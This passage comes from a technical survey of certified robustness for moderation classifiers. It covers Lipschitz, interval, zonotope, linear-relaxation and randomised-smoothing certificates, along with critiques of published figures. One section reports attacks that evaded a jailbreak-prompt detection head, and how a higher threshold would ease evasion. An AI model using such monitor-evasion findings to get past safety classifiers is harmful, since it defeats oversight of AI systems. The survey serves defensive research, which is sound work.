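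A crude repair for networks with one convolutional layer is to multiply the constant by q. The resulting bound is valid because an insertion or deletion affects at most q windows, each of which contributes a change of at most M(K)·M(E). With a window width of ten, a text needs a published radius of at least ten edits to be certified against one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list radii up to ten for 1,000 texts from Fake-News, a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. In their l1 version of the network, the published certificates cover 88.93% of the texts at one edit and 4.27% at ten, so the repair would reduce certified accuracy at one edit to 4.27%. A more careful count of the affected windows would recover some of the difference.

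None of this shows that the published certificates are wrong for particular messages. Trained filters may not resemble the one in the example, and the exhaustive check gives the true robust accuracy at one edit without using the theorem. There was no exhaustive check at two edits, so those published figures depend on a proof that holds only for replacements.

### How much of the gap comes from a loose bound

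The table shows the versions of LipsLev that use the l2 distance between vectors. AG-News contains news stories labelled by topic, SST-2 contains sentences about films, and IMDB contains full film reviews. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts, while the other test sets had up to 1,000. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test set | Unaltered texts | Under attack, one edit | Every single edit checked | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
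|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 88.67% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 71.33% |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.87% | 46.73% | 8.67% | 0.87% |

On AG-News, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by 23.40 percentage points. Texts where the attack missed a successful edit account for only 0.13 of those points. The other 23.27 points, or 99% of the gap, come from texts on which no single edit succeeds but which the bound is too loose to certify. On SST-2 and IMDB, the loose bound accounts for 34 and 38 points, and missed edits account for at most 0.14. Correcting the constant for insertions would lower certified accuracy without changing the other columns, so the loose bound would explain a larger share of the gap.

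The bound is loose because few real edits come close to the worst case it assumes. In that case, the edit involves the two characters whose vectors are furthest apart, or the longest vector, and affects every window in the worst way. The effects also all add up in the direction that most helps a rival category.

At two character edits, the AG-News classifier's accuracy was 46.47% under attack, and its certified accuracy was 13.93%. The exhaustive check ran out of time, so it is unknown how much of the 32.54-point gap comes from errors the attack missed and how much from a loose bound. A single AG-News text can have as many as 85,686 variants at one edit and billions at two. Checking all one-edit variants took 29 seconds per text on average, while computing a certificate took about a hundredth of a second. For a single edit, a moderation team that can wait half a minute per message would do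 better to check every variant, since this gives an exact answer. Certificates become useful at larger distances, although certified accuracy is much lower there.

Short texts were harder to certify. On SST-2, certified sentences averaged 127 characters and uncertified ones 98. The exhaustive check found a similar gap, with averages of 110 and 93, so part of the difference arises because short sentences are in fact less robust. A single character matters more in a short sentence, and a longer text gives the network more positions over which to accumulate a margin. Abusive messages are often much shorter than news stories or reviews, so these results may be optimistic for moderation.

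Adding convolutional layers lowered both accuracy and certified accuracy. LipsLev can't be applied directly to today's encoders. Their tokenisers group characters into larger pieces, so one edit may change how a whole word is split. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

### Penalising the constant or enforcing it

A gentler option is to leave the layers unconstrained and add a penalty proportional to G to the training loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the two approaches on SST-2 validation sentences. The results for the l2 version were:

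| Training | Unaltered sentences | Certified, one edit | Final constant G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Constraint enforced | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty weight to 0.01 cut the Lipschitz constant to a fifteenth of its original value, but the network certified almost no sentences because the margins shrank too. At 0.1 it certified the most sentences, but its accuracy was barely better than the 55.7% from always giving the more common label. Always giving the same label would also have a certified accuracy of 55.7% at any number of edits, because the decision never changes, compared with 18.69% for the best LipsLev result on the SST-2 test set.

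Certified accuracy therefore has to be considered together with accuracy on unaltered texts. The comparison also includes no penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. A value in that range might have performed as well as the enforced constraint, but finding it would require the tuning that enforcement avoids.

Penalising sensitivity can also make a classifier harder to attack without certifying anything. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) bounds how fast each output of a layer can change with each input, and adds the sum of these bounds to the training loss. On IMDB reviews, the accuracy of a recurrent network under three word-substitution attacks rose from at most 1.6% to between 76.8% and 84.3%. The paper's introduction describes the 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but the results table gives it as accuracy under the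 least successful of the three attacks and contains no certified accuracies.

Turning Bouri and Saoud's matrix into certificates would take more work. For recurrent networks, it covers only the last step of reading a text, so a proof would have to chain the bounds over all the steps. They also state in their appendix, incorrectly, that the matrix's largest entry is a Lipschitz constant. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. With l-infinity distances, the correct constant is the largest row sum.

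### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic tracks the possible range of every number in the network instead of using one constant per layer. Suppose each input x_i lies between l_i and u_i, and a layer computes Wx + b. Split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The output then lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the top. For example, if x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the logit 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 has a lowest value of 1.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 1.0 and a highest value of 2.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 2.0, so no input in these ranges can bring it below zero. For ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the input range gives the output range. Repeating these rules layer by layer is called interval bound propagation.

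Such ranges are poorly suited to character edits. If any character may change, the range at every position has to include every character's vector, and the resulting box contains every text of the same length. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoided this by starting from the texts that differ from the original in one character. They passed each text through the first layer and took the smallest and largest results as the range. To cover k replacements, they multiplied each text's difference from the original by k before applying the first layer. This works because making k changes together has the same effect on the input vectors as averaging k changes that are each k times as large.

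They considered only typos that hit a neighbouring key, which gave at most 722 variants for an AG-News text. Allowing insertions and deletions raises the maximum to 85,686 and changes the text's length, which rules out the multiplication by k. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparison, a version of the earlier method adapted to substitutions, insertions and deletions took slightly longer than checking every variant and could not handle more than one edit. It certified 29.10% of AG-News texts, fewer than LipsLev. It certified 16.06% of SST-2 sentences and 37.57% of IMDB reviews, more than LipsLev in both cases. None of these networks had interval training, which required too much computation with so many variants.

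### Is the box exact for a linear classifier?

Thapliyal used interval arithmetic to certify the previous section's toxic-comment classifier, which updates its state after every token. Thapliyal describes the method as exact, which would mean no better proof exists for these weights.

To test this, write u_t for the embedding of token t and T for the number of tokens. The new state is A times the old state plus B·u_t, and the logit is C times the final state plus D·u_T. Substituting each state into the next gives

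logit = (CB + D)·u_T + CAB·u_{T−1} + CA²B·u_{T−2} + … + CA^{T−1}B·u₁.

This is a linear head with a separate weight vector for each position. If every coordinate can shift by δ, the most that the logit can move in either direction is

δ · ( ‖CB + D‖₁ + ‖CAB‖₁ + … + ‖CA^{T−1}B‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Interval propagation instead takes the absolute value of every entry of A, B, C and D before multiplying, so effects that would cancel in the real classifier add up. Suppose that a token's only coordinate raises two state numbers equally and the logit is their difference. The logit can't move at all, but the box lets one state number rise while the other falls, and gives a range of ±2δ.

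Over many tokens, interval propagation can greatly overestimate how far the logit can move. Suppose A has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6), the two coordinates of each token embedding feed directly into the two state numbers, and the logit is the first state number. Applying A twice multiplies the state by 0.72, so old shifts fade. If each embedding coordinate shifts by at most δ, the logit can move by at most 7.9δ over 64 tokens. Interval propagation gives a bound of about 584,000δ because the absolute values in each row of A sum to 1.2, so its bound on old shifts grows by a factor of 1.2 with each token.

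Thapliyal's certificates remain valid, since an oversized box only makes them more conservative, but the certified shares are only lower limits on what the same weights allow. The comparison between the versions with and without the penalty on A may also partly reflect how much the box overestimates each matrix. The exact formula requires only 64 small matrix products, which depend on a comment's length but not its wording, so a team could compute them once and reuse them.

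The formula also allows a certificate for synonym substitutions. Since the logit is a sum with one term per position, an analyst can find the most damaging permitted synonym at each position separately and add up the changes. The total is the exact worst-case change in the logit over all combinations of synonyms, with no need for a region of embedding space. The same method works for logistic regression on the average of the token embeddings.

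### Why 64 tokens matter

The factors of about 62 and 2,900 in the previous section come from a geometric sum. If every token adds the same amount of uncertainty to the state and each later step multiplies that uncertainty by the row sum a, the total after 64 tokens is 1 + a + a² + … + a⁶³ = (1 − a⁶⁴)/(1 − a) times the amount one token adds.

With the penalty, shifts hardly fade over 64 tokens, since they add up to 62, compared with 64 if they did not fade. The sum would eventually level off at 1,000, but after 64 tokens it has reached only 6% of that. Thapliyal reports that the certified share stops falling beyond 64 tokens. This is more likely because the classifier cuts comments off at 64 tokens, so a longer limit gives it no more text, than because the penalised classifier has reached its steady state, as Thapliyal infers. The share also levels off for the classifier without the penalty,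 which has no steady-state bound.

Many of the margins were also very small. The amount the logit can move is proportional to δ, so the 0.11 to 0.18 reported for most comments at δ = 0.001 becomes 0.011 to 0.018 at δ = 0.0001. Yet about 41% of correctly classified comments had no certificate even at that smaller radius. Most of them must therefore have logits within about 0.02 of zero, which means scores between 0.495 and 0.505. A very small change can reverse decisions that close, so a better bound would not give these comments a useful radius.

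The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the certified share with the penalty as 59% in some places and 68% in another, while a test of different lengths gives 62.9% for 64 tokens. For the classifier without the penalty, the share reaches zero by 32 tokens according to the text, but is 41.0% at 64 tokens in the main table. The benefit of the penalty appears consistently, but its size is uncertain.

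### Attacks on a head without certificates

None of these certificates covers Thapliyal's larger head for detecting jailbreak prompts. An attacker with the head's weights evaded it on every plainly worded harmful request tested, and an attacker who could see only its scores evaded it on 93% of 30 such requests. Neither attack succeeded on requests placed inside a role-play scenario or a similar template.

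In a different test in the same paper, Thapliyal used 20 plainly worded requests to search for harmful shifts of the token embeddings within an l2 distance of 0.5. The average logit fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and no label changed. The later attacks replaced whole words and were not confined to that region, so this test did not measure robustness to them.

At the default threshold, the head flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. Raising the threshold to a logit of 2.46 cut this to 1.0% while still detecting 99.0% of harmful prompts. But it would also reduce the average margin of the plainly worded requests from about 3.7 to 1.2, so an attacker would need to lower the score much less to evade detection. The reported success rates are for the default threshold.

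### When the state update depends on the input

In newer state-space models such as Mamba, the matrices that update the state depend on the current token, so the formula for the linear classifier no longer applies. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a bound for this case that holds at any length. It concerns a single state number h, which each step updates by the rule

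new h = a · old h + (1 − a) · c,

where the current input determines both the target c and the weight a, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight depends on a quantity called the timescale. A short timescale puts a close to 1, so the state hardly changes.

Humphries and Midgley show that if a perturbation multiplies or divides the timescale by at most e^ρ, it changes a by at most (e^ρ − 1)·(1 − a). A step that adds little new information therefore adds little new error, and errors cannot accumulate as they can in a plain sum. Suppose the targets change by at most η, the perturbed run's targets never exceed M in size, and both runs start from the same state, also of size at most M. The two runs then stay within η + 2M(e^ρ − 1) of each other, however long the input. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02.

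A complete Mamba block has many more stages, and the bound for the whole block is far looser. Humphries and Midgley calculated it for small networks trained on one day of stock-market orders, and it was between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest effect their attacks found. When they instead bounded the effect of small changes around particular inputs, the result was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. Nearly all the looseness came from requiring one bound to hold for every input. A moderation certificate only has to cover the neighbourhood of one message, so it can use the tighter, local calculation.

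## Bounds through a transformer encoder

Dividing the head's certified radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for the token embeddings. For example, if the head's radius were 0.30 and the encoder's constant were 10, the token embeddings could shift by up to 0.03 without changing the classification. Standard transformers have no finite constant that holds for every input, so researchers have either redesigned the architecture to obtain one or bounded the output only near a particular message.

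### Attention, normalisation and residual connections

An attention layer updates each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. From each vector x_i it computes a query W_Q·x_i, a key W_K·x_i and a value W_V·x_i. Token i's score for token j, s_ij, is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The softmax function turns these scores into weights e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_in)), and the output for token i is the average of the values with these weights.

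A small example shows why no constant can bound how much a self-attention layer magnifies a change in its input. Let the tokens be single numbers and all the weights be 1, and take the sequence (0, 10, −10). The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8, which is 58 times the shift. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, a shift of 0.01 moves the output by 57.5, a factor of 5,750. The factor grows without limit as the tokens get larger, because the token vectors determine both the scores and the values that the layer averages.

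A finite bound does exist if the token vectors cannot exceed some length δ. Luo and colleagues quote one that Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 for a sequence of n tokens:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖A‖²·δ⁴·(4n + 1) + n ), where A = W_Kᵀ·W_Q/√d.

Real encoders limit the length of each vector because layer normalisation rescales it before or after attention. For vectors of 768 numbers, a common size, the rescaled length is about √768 ≈ 27.7. If ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1, the bound for one attention layer with 512 input tokens is about 60,000.

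Layer normalisation creates another difficulty because it greatly enlarges differences between vectors whose coordinates are nearly equal. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which is small for such vectors. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (−1, 1), making the distance between them 100 times larger. Software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the enlargement to a factor of 1/√ε, or about 316 with PyTorch's default of ε = 0.00001.

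A residual connection can double the Lipschitz bound even when the block it goes around has a constant of 1. A 12-layer encoder has 24 residual connections, one around each attention block and one around each feed-forward block. If each one doubled the bound, the total would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and a head radius of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.00000002 at the token embeddings.

### Architectures with a finite constant

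Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proposed L2 attention in 2021. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, so a token gives little weight to tokens far from it. In the example with 10 and −10, the distant tokens get almost no weight, and moving the first token by 0.1 moves its output by 0.1. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound worsens with sequence length. The bound also requires queries and keys to share their weights. If W_Q were 0 and the other weights 1, the output for the sequence (R, −R) would change at a rate of about R² as the first token moves, which again has no limit as R grows.

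LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues designed in 2023 for images, changes every component that makes a transformer hard to bound. It scores tokens by a scaled cosine similarity, which does not grow with the vectors' length. Its normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and its residual connections give the block's output a small weight.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build attention from a gradient step. Their layer subtracts η times an attention average from the token, where the average is the gradient of a convex function. This step cannot push two points apart if η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of a value vector. For the sequence (0, 10, −10), that limit is 0.02. With η = 0.02, moving the token being updated from 0 to 0.1 while holding the tokens it reads fixed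 changes the layer's output by 0.015, compared with 5.8 for the attention average alone.

Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz limits on a bounded set of inputs, for any number of tokens. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The constant of 1 applies only while the other tokens stay fixed. When they change too, a different constant applies, which depends on the range of the inputs and the number of layers. Rewording a message usually changes many tokens, so a moderation certificate would need this second constant.

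### What the constraint costs in accuracy

LipsFormer does not limit how large its weight matrices grow during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits their size after every training step. It also removes layer normalisation and adopts two architectural changes from earlier work.

The new residual connection computes (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output, where N is the number of layers. If every block has Lipschitz constant c, the whole stack's constant is at most (1 + (c − 1)/N)^N. This bound equals 1 when c is 1 and stays below 2.72 when c is 2, at any depth.

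The other change divides attention scores by d instead of √d. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its l2 length divided by √d. The dot product of a query and a key of RMS 1 can be as large as d. With d = 64, the usual scaling lets scores reach 8, while the new scaling keeps them between −1 and 1, so a small change in the input cannot move much attention weight from one token to another. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as no token's RMS exceeds 1.

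They compared two ways of limiting the weights. Spectral normalisation shrinks the whole matrix, while their own method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks it in the directions it stretches too much. Both worked best with the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum size, so the training procedure can calculate how much to shrink a matrix to keep it within its limit.

The constraint did little harm to performance at 2 million parameters. A three-layer network with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the standard model may not have been carefully tuned.

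The results were very different for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. These models predict the next token from a large vocabulary, so their accuracies are not comparable with the 60% for characters.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, tuned for fast training | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
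| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues, spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues, spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the others. Its bound is useless for certification because a margin of 1 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁴, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot resolve differences much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ near 1.

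The bound is so large because a limit of 16 per matrix allows a feed-forward block with two matrices to have a constant of up to 227. Activations may then also exceed an RMS of 1, which loosens the bound on the next attention layer, and the effect compounds with depth. In practice, the network's largest activation on 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the standard model's. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case, so the 10²⁶⁴ probably comes largely from how the bound is calculated.

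A bound of 10 would be useful for moderation. If a classifier with one logit had this bound, and every word's synonyms lay within an RMS distance of 0.1, replacing any number of words with synonyms could move the logit by at most 1, because the distance is the largest shift of any token, not the sum of the shifts. Any message with a score above 0.73 would stay flagged. Predicting the next word of web text is much harder than recognising abuse, so the drop from 39.4% to 21.2% may overstate how much performance a moderation classifier would lose. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure that loss, since they trained language models and tested resistance to attacks only on small image networks.

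In October 2026, Brau and colleagues reported that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

Image classifiers without attention have scaled much further. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters. Each of its mixing layers computes RᵀS(Rx), where R is an orthogonal matrix and S shifts features to neighbouring positions in the image. Both operations preserve distances, so the mixing layers have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth. The optimiser keeps R orthogonal throughout training. However, LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on rounding errors in the whole pipeline.

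Unlike a transformer, LipNeXt mixes positions in a fixed pattern. Attention combines positions according to their content, which involves the product of queries and keys that has no global bound. A fixed pattern would suit text less well, because inserting one word shifts every later word. The edited message could then be very far from the original when the two are compared position by position.

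### Boxes around one message

The first bounds covering all permitted word substitutions in a message used synonym boxes. In the 2019 experiments described earlier, Jia and colleagues built each box by recording the lowest and highest value in each coordinate across the vectors of a word and its permitted substitutes. They then used interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over every combination of points in these boxes, so a single calculation covered every variant of a review. Their networks were convolutional, recurrent or built on a simple form of attention, and much smaller than today's encoders.

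The box also contains vectors that match no word. Suppose that "stupid" has the vector (1, 3), "dumb" has (3, 1), and the logit is x₁ + x₂ − 3. Each word gives a logit of 1, so the classifier flags both. The smallest box around them lets each coordinate range from 1 to 3, so it includes the point (1, 1), where the logit is −1. The classifier therefore cannot be certified on this box, even though it flags both words. In 300 dimensions a box has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ corners, while Jia and colleagues allowed at most nine words per position, including the original.

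A zonotope can describe the region more precisely. It is the set of points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m·g_m, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each vector g is a direction in which the point can move. In the example, c = (2, 2) and the single direction g = (1, −1) give exactly the line from one word to the other. Along this line the logit is (2 + β) + (2 − β) − 3 = 1, so the proof succeeds. The zonotope retains the information that one coordinate rises as the other falls, which the box discards.

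A linear layer maps one zonotope to another without loss. At a nonlinear step such as ReLU or softmax, the verifier has to enclose the true result in a slightly larger zonotope, usually by adding new directions. The error from these enclosures accumulates layer by layer. If the final zonotope still lies entirely on one side of the threshold, the verifier certifies the label.

### Bounding the product inside attention

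Linear relaxation is the main alternative to zonotopes. In place of a lowest and highest number for each quantity, it keeps a lower and an upper linear function of earlier quantities, which allows some effects to cancel later. Attention is hard for this method because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

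q·k ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U,

and the same argument with the opposite ends of the ranges gives

q·k ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

In 2020, Shi and colleagues built a transformer verifier that always used the upper bound with k_U and q_L. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that a fixed choice often gives looser results than necessary. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the two upper bounds on q·k are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. When a later layer computes q·k − q + k, which has a true maximum of 1, the first bound gives exactly 1, while the second gives 5, which is worse than the 3 from interval arithmetic. For q·k + q − k, the first bound gives 5 and the second gives 1.

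Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. One version of the verifier, r-BuFFeT, uses a quick rule to pick one of the two for each product. The slower o-BuFFeT starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts all of them by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive or time runs out. The bounds are valid at every step, so a failed search wastes time but doesn't produce a false certificate.

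### A certified toxicity classifier

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) uses zonotopes to certify a transformer that detects toxic comments. The model has three transformer blocks and 8-dimensional token embeddings, compared with 768 dimensions in the standard version of BERT. Its test accuracy was 95%. The paper leaves out BERT and larger encoders because verifying them was intractable.

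The classifier's embedding table was trained first, to place toxic words close together and unrelated words further apart, and was then frozen before the classifier was trained. The perturbation set includes every change that moves each coordinate of each token embedding in a sentence by at most ε. For each of 50 sentences, a binary search found the largest ε for which the label provably stays the same.

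Chen and colleagues set a threshold for the radius using a list of toxic terms. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each term in the embedding table and took the largest l-infinity distance between a term and its neighbours. A sentence counted as certified if its radius reached this threshold, and 25 of the 50 sentences did. The radii run from 0.0004 to 0.0063, which puts the threshold at about 0.0045. The embedding coordinates span 1.70, so the certified shift is roughly 0.3% of their range.

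The 50% figure comes from 50 sentences, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%. The sample mixed toxic and neutral comments, and the score does not require the label to be correct, so certified accuracy on toxic comments could be quite different. The paper also describes the sentences as held-out data in one place and as training data in another.

A more serious problem is that a word's nearest neighbours are often not synonyms. The neighbours of "gay" include "ass", and a racial slur has "monkey" among its neighbours. If the method certifies a neutral comment that mentions gay people, the label is guaranteed to stay neutral even after an insult replaces "gay". This happens because the pre-training pulls every term on a list of bad words into one cluster, regardless of meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate would also cover disguised spellings such as "azzhole",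 but it does so only if the vector for the new spelling falls inside the box. They also state that most of the word pairs they list lie within the certified radius of every sentence, but three sentences have radii below 0.0015 and the closest listed pair is 0.0024 apart.

A companion experiment shows how much the result depends on the embedding table. A classifier predicted from a description of a person whether they earned over $50,000, and the certificate had to cover changes of gendered words. Without the special pre-training, the embeddings of "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and no sentence could be certified. Pre-training reduced the distance to at most 0.0003, and 90% of sentences were certified in a model with eight blocks. The classifier became certifiable because it could hardly distinguish the two words. This is desirable for gender in a salary prediction, but in moderation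 it is safe only when the words in a cluster are interchangeable.

Depth mattered just as much. With ten blocks instead of eight, accuracy stayed at 88% but the certified share fell from 90% to 12%. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper model was less robust or only harder to verify.

### Tighter bounds and larger models in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on larger networks that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. Their standard transformers had up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. They also verified TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and about 14.5 million parameters. For comparison, LeanGuard's encoder has 395 million.

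The new bounds made little difference on the one-layer model. On the six-layer model, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from the method of Shi and colleagues, and r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These are the best cases among 140 verification tasks per model, so the typical gain is smaller. Finding the largest radius for a film review sentence in the six-layer model took 11 seconds with the older method, 13 seconds with r-BuFFeT and 16 minutes with o-BuFFeT. An operator could use o-BuFFeT to audit a few hundred test messages, but it is too slow to check live traffic.

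The perturbation set is also narrow. Only one word in each sentence could change, and the sum of the absolute shifts in its embedding coordinates could not exceed ε. This region is far smaller than a box that lets every coordinate move by ε. The standard transformers used layer normalisation without division by the standard deviation, which removes one source of amplification. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few real words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions built around meaningful text.

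*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines how loose such bounds are. The usual methods bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, even when no single input could produce all of them together. Ataei's method bounds the whole attention head at once. Halving the allowed shift cuts the possible error in its bound to about a quarter but only halves the output's true range of movement, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that range. Interval bounds, by contrast, overestimate the movement by a fixed proportion however small the shift.

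The new bound was tighter than those from two standard linear relaxation methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20, on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The comparison perturbed each head's input vectors, so it applies to single heads and does not certify the model from input text to output.

Ataei also shows that the difficulty of the problem depends on the perturbation set. If all the tokens can move within boxes, finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If each position instead has a list of permitted substitutes, the exact answer is easy to compute. The verifier first chooses a substitute for the token whose output it is calculating, which fixes the query. The head's output in a given direction is then a weighted average of numbers h_j, with weights proportional to e^(s_j). This average can exceed a value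 r only if the sum of e^(s_j)·(h_j − r) can be positive. Each remaining position contributes one term, so the verifier can pick the substitute that makes each term largest separately. It then repeats the calculation for other values of r and other choices of the query token.

For the first attention layer of an encoder, a synonym list is therefore more faithful to the text than a box and easier to handle. This advantage is lost at the next layer, where each token's vector depends on the substitutions at every position. With nine options for each of 20 words, a token can have as many as 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, different vectors at that layer, so the verifier has to enclose them in a continuous region again.

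## Certificates by random sampling

Interval, zonotope and Lipschitz methods follow a change through every layer of the network, which becomes intractable for large encoders. Randomised smoothing instead runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly altered copies of a message and returns the most common label. A small change to the message barely changes the distribution of the copies, so it can only slightly change how often the classifier gives each label, regardless of the classifier's internals. The method therefore works with an encoder of any size, including one available only through an API.

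The certificate covers the vote but not the ordinary classifier behind it, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote and run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times per message. The guarantee also holds with a stated confidence, whereas deterministic methods such as LipsLev are meant to give guarantees that hold with certainty.

### Gaussian noise on an embedding

Suppose each copy adds an independent random number to every coordinate of an embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. *Text-CRS* quotes the certified radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019:

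R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.128. Shifting the embedding by an l2 distance of less than 0.128 cannot change the vote.

The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give the same label to 90% of the noisy copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, the vote is easiest to overturn when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of length d reduces the top label's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.1 reduces it from 0.90 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.128 reduces it to 0.50. The same shift can't reduce the share further for any other classifier that starts at 0.90, so the radius is valid for all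 of them.

A linear head has this kind of boundary. If an embedding lies at distance r from it, the share of copies on the correct side is Φ(r/σ), and the formula gives R = r for any σ. Smoothing therefore doesn't improve on the exact radius already available for a linear head. It might help with heads that have hidden layers, where the product bound can be loose. It would also take little compute, because the encoder runs only once and the small head classifies all the noisy copies.

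With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, however, the noise has a typical length of about 5.5, while many encoders scale the embedding itself to length 1. A head with hidden layers would probably need training on noisy embeddings to stay accurate.

### Estimating the vote

The operator estimates p_A from samples because it can't be computed exactly for a large network. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the number of copies that get the top label to calculate a lower limit on p_A, which has at most a chosen probability of being above the true value. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the top label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius in the example falls from 0.128 to about 0.111. With 90,000 of 100,000 copies, the radius is about 0.126. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.993, which caps the radius at 2.46σ.

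*Text-CRS* uses 99.9% confidence, but *CERT-ED* and *CluCERT* use 95%. At 95%, as many as 50 in every 1,000 certificates could be based on a limit that is too high.

Sampling can also give the wrong label to an attacked message inside the certified radius. The certificate applies to the exact vote shares, and near the edge of the radius the correct label's share may be only 0.51. A vote among 100 copies would then produce a majority for the wrong label nearly 40% of the time. The operator can draw more copies when the vote is close, or send such messages to a human moderator.

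### Masking words

Random masking gives a certificate measured in the number of changed words. *CluCERT* traces it to a method that Levine and Feizi devised for images in 2020, which Zeng and colleagues adapted to text in 2021 as RanMASK. The method makes copies of the message, each of which keeps k of the n words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask symbol.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. To compare the two messages, choose the same random positions in both. If none of the changed words is among those kept, the masked copies are identical and get the same label. The probability of this is the overlap

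ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In the worst case, all the remaining copies switch from the top label to the runner-up. The top label then loses 1 − ρ of the vote and the runner-up gains as much. The lead, meaning the difference between their vote shares, shrinks by at most twice that amount, so the label cannot change if

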